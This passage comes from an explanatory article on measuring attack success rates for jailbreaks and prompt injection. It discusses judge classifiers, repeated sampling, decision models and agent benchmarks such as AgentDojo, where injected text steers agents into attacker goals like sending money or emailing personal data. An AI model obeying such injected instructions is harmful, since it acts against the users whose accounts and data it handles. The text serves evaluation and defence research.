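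In Wan and colleagues' results, the HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer than Llama-2, while OpenAI Moderation made it look less safe. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. It detected 17 of the 22 human-labelled successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

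### Changed decisions and chosen decisions

Some systems avoid much of the matching problem because their output is a choice, a true-or-false judgment or a score. *DecisionRobust* tests such decision models with prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts an instruction into the material the model reads. These are the results for six models on text tasks, counting a sample as a success if any version of the injection worked:

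| Model | Decision changed to a wrong one | Attacker's decision reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenJEV | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| AutoTrust | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Jev | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| Bosun | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Liquid D1 | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| KEV | 22.5% | 18.3% |

The two rates are much closer than in most of the image results. One reason is that many of the questions have only two answers, so any wrong answer to them is the one the attacker wanted. Another is that the injected text explicitly names the target.

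The gap is widest when the model has to give a score. On a set of robot-arm tasks, injections made 70.6% of Jev's scores wrong but never produced the attacker's target score. The target was the end of the scale farthest from the correct score, and an attack succeeded only if the output was within 0.5 of that target. An attacker who only wants to raise or lower a score would count many of those misses as successes, so the evaluator should set the tolerance to fit the attacker's goal.

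For text injection, the benchmark's main results count samples, while its results on a smaller, curated set count candidates (individual versions of an attack). The benchmark tested Jev on each question with four wordings of the injection in the text Jev was judging. Individually, the wordings produced the decision the attacker wanted for 20.3%, 30.1%, 20.6% and 10.5% of samples, an average of about 20%, which is the success rate per candidate. At least one wording worked for 41.9% of samples, so the success rate per sample is about twice as high.

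The curated results also need careful interpretation because the benchmark was more likely to include candidates that had fooled several models. Still, they show that a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. GLiNER2.5-Decide, a small model, made errors on only 11.4% of the edited texts, an untargeted score, but gave the attacker's answer to 55.3% of the injections.

### Repeated attempts and comparisons between studies

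Language models are often randomized too, so an attacker can gain by trying again. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A 2% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, over 50 attempts.

That result assumes that every input has the same 2% chance. If half the inputs have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the attacker succeeds on only about 44% of inputs in 50 attempts. If 2% of inputs always succeed and the rest never do, repetition doesn't help. The four wordings tried on Jev show the same effect. If they were independent, we would expect success on 60% of samples, but the actual figure was 41.9% because the wordings tended to work on the same samples.

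The US AI Safety Institute found that repeating attacks on agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, two attempts alone would have given 82%. Evaluators should therefore repeat the attack on each input and report the measured rate, rather than extrapolate from a single-attempt average.

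Chouldechova and colleagues show how repeated sampling can distort a comparison between studies or attacks. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. It sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and kept the one most likely to succeed, but sampled only one response per request for the older method. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

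They also sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request, with settings that made the responses highly random, and got a success rate of 83% on one Llama 2 model. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. A study that allows many attempts should therefore include repeated sampling of unmodified requests as a baseline.

An attack success rate can be meaningless because of the requests used to measure it. In the set of 160 "harmful" requests behind that comparison, between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the provider's rules. Counting answers to the other nine as successful attacks is like counting image 6 as a successful attack toward "truck" when the classifier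 had already labelled it a truck.

They conclude that success rates can be compared only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. To be comparable in practice, two language-model studies need the same success criterion, similar requests, the same number of attempts and known judge errors. Few pairs of published studies are likely to meet all four conditions.

### Agents and injected instructions

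An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a bank account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of agents that read material containing injected instructions. Each case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. Code inspects the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

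The benchmark has three scores:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks completed without an attack;
- utility under attack: the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection;
- targeted success rate: the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes call 100% minus utility under attack the untargeted success rate. Whether it behaves like one depends on a detail. Suppose 100 cases turn out as follows:

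| | Attacker's goal met | Attacker's goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 10 | 50 |
| User's task not completed | 10 | 30 |

The targeted success rate is 20%. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as completing the task without harmful side effects, which gives 50% here and an untargeted rate of 50%. *SecOPD* (2026) describes the same score as success on the user's task, and notes that the benchmark's measures aren't mutually exclusive. This definition gives 60% and an untargeted rate of 40%, which excludes the 10 cases where the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Under this definition, an agent that always completed both would have an untargeted rate of 0% and a targeted rate of 100%, so a targeted success would no longer count as an untargeted one. Publishing all four cells avoids the ambiguity.

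Some user tasks fail under attack because the agent is weak or the benchmark is flawed. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 24.85% of user tasks under attack and met 4.24% of the attacker's goals. If every failed task counted as an untargeted success, the rate would be about 75%, but much of that probably reflects a weak agent. Counting only the tasks that the agent completes without an injection would remove most of these failures. It wouldn't fix a flaw that *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found in the benchmark, where the injected text sometimes replaces information the user's task requires. In one case, it overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay.

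Low targeted rates can be misleading too. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a goal with two parts, booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal data. The agent often did one but not the other, so the score for that goal was 0%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed score, which counts attempts at the harmful action even if some details are missing or wrong. The paper also reports a targeted rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. The researchers found that the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing, so they told it to act without asking for clarification.

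Other papers change the scoring rule or the test cases. *SecInfer* (2025) counts a success whenever the agent calls the tool the attacker named, and uses only two attacker goals, both from Slack, one of the benchmark's four environments. Debenedetti and colleagues had found Slack unusually easy to attack, with a 92% success rate against GPT-4o. *SecInfer*'s results therefore aren't comparable with results from the full benchmark, which has 949 cases in the version that both *SecInfer* and *SecOPD* used.

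Attack success also depends on how the user words the task. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. Its attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of the most open-ended tasks and 13.9% of the fully specified ones.

Evaluators should also report benign utility next to the targeted rate, because an agent that refused every task would have a perfect targeted score. In *AutoDojo*, a fixed set of injections succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to 0.0% but cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The filter did not fully stop *AutoDojo*'s own attack, which succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

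*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition with a stricter goal, in which 464 participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. The published rates divide successes by attempts, so they depend on how skilled and persistent the participants were.

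### Which untargeted scores have a counterpart

Loss of task performance is easy to adapt to these systems. For agents it is the drop from benign utility to utility under attack, and for speech it is the rise in word error rate. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) converts that rise into a success rate by counting the recordings where it reaches a chosen threshold. For text answers, the scoring software can exaggerate the loss. *SecOPD* checked 46 mathematics answers that the software marked wrong after a model was trained to resist injections, and found that 12 were correct but badly formatted or extracted.

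Running the unchanged input several times can also serve as a counterpart to the random-noise baseline. *DecisionRobust* ran each unchanged sample eight times on Jev. Depending on the task, Jev gave at least one wrong answer on 0% to 10% of the samples it had originally answered correctly.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) notes that for speech recognition, as for images, a strong enough untargeted guarantee would also rule out targeted attacks. But a guarantee that an agent completes the user's task doesn't rule them out, since the agent might also carry out the attacker's instruction.

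The rough equivalent of pixel distance in audio is the signal-to-noise ratio. *Hearing the Unspoken* holds it at 20 decibels, so the added sound has one hundredth of the power of the speech. Text has no comparable measure. Changing "awful" to "aiful" in a film review made four of the six decision models in *DecisionRobust* classify the review as positive, although a person would still read it as negative. Adding the word "not" is also a small edit, but it can reverse the correct answer.

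*DecisionRobust* therefore limits how much an edit can change the text's meaning, rather than the size of the edit. It uses the label check mentioned earlier, which requires two other language models to both still give the original correct answer after the edit. This requirement reduced the success rate of text edits on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%.

Even that limit doesn't suit injected instructions, which aren't meant to preserve the text. Evaluators can instead limit where attackers may write, what they know and how many attempts they get. In AgentDojo, an injection that addressed GPT-4o by the wrong name succeeded about half as often as one that used the right name. The number of attempts can also replace the perturbation budget on the horizontal axis of a success-budget curve, which then shows how quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts.
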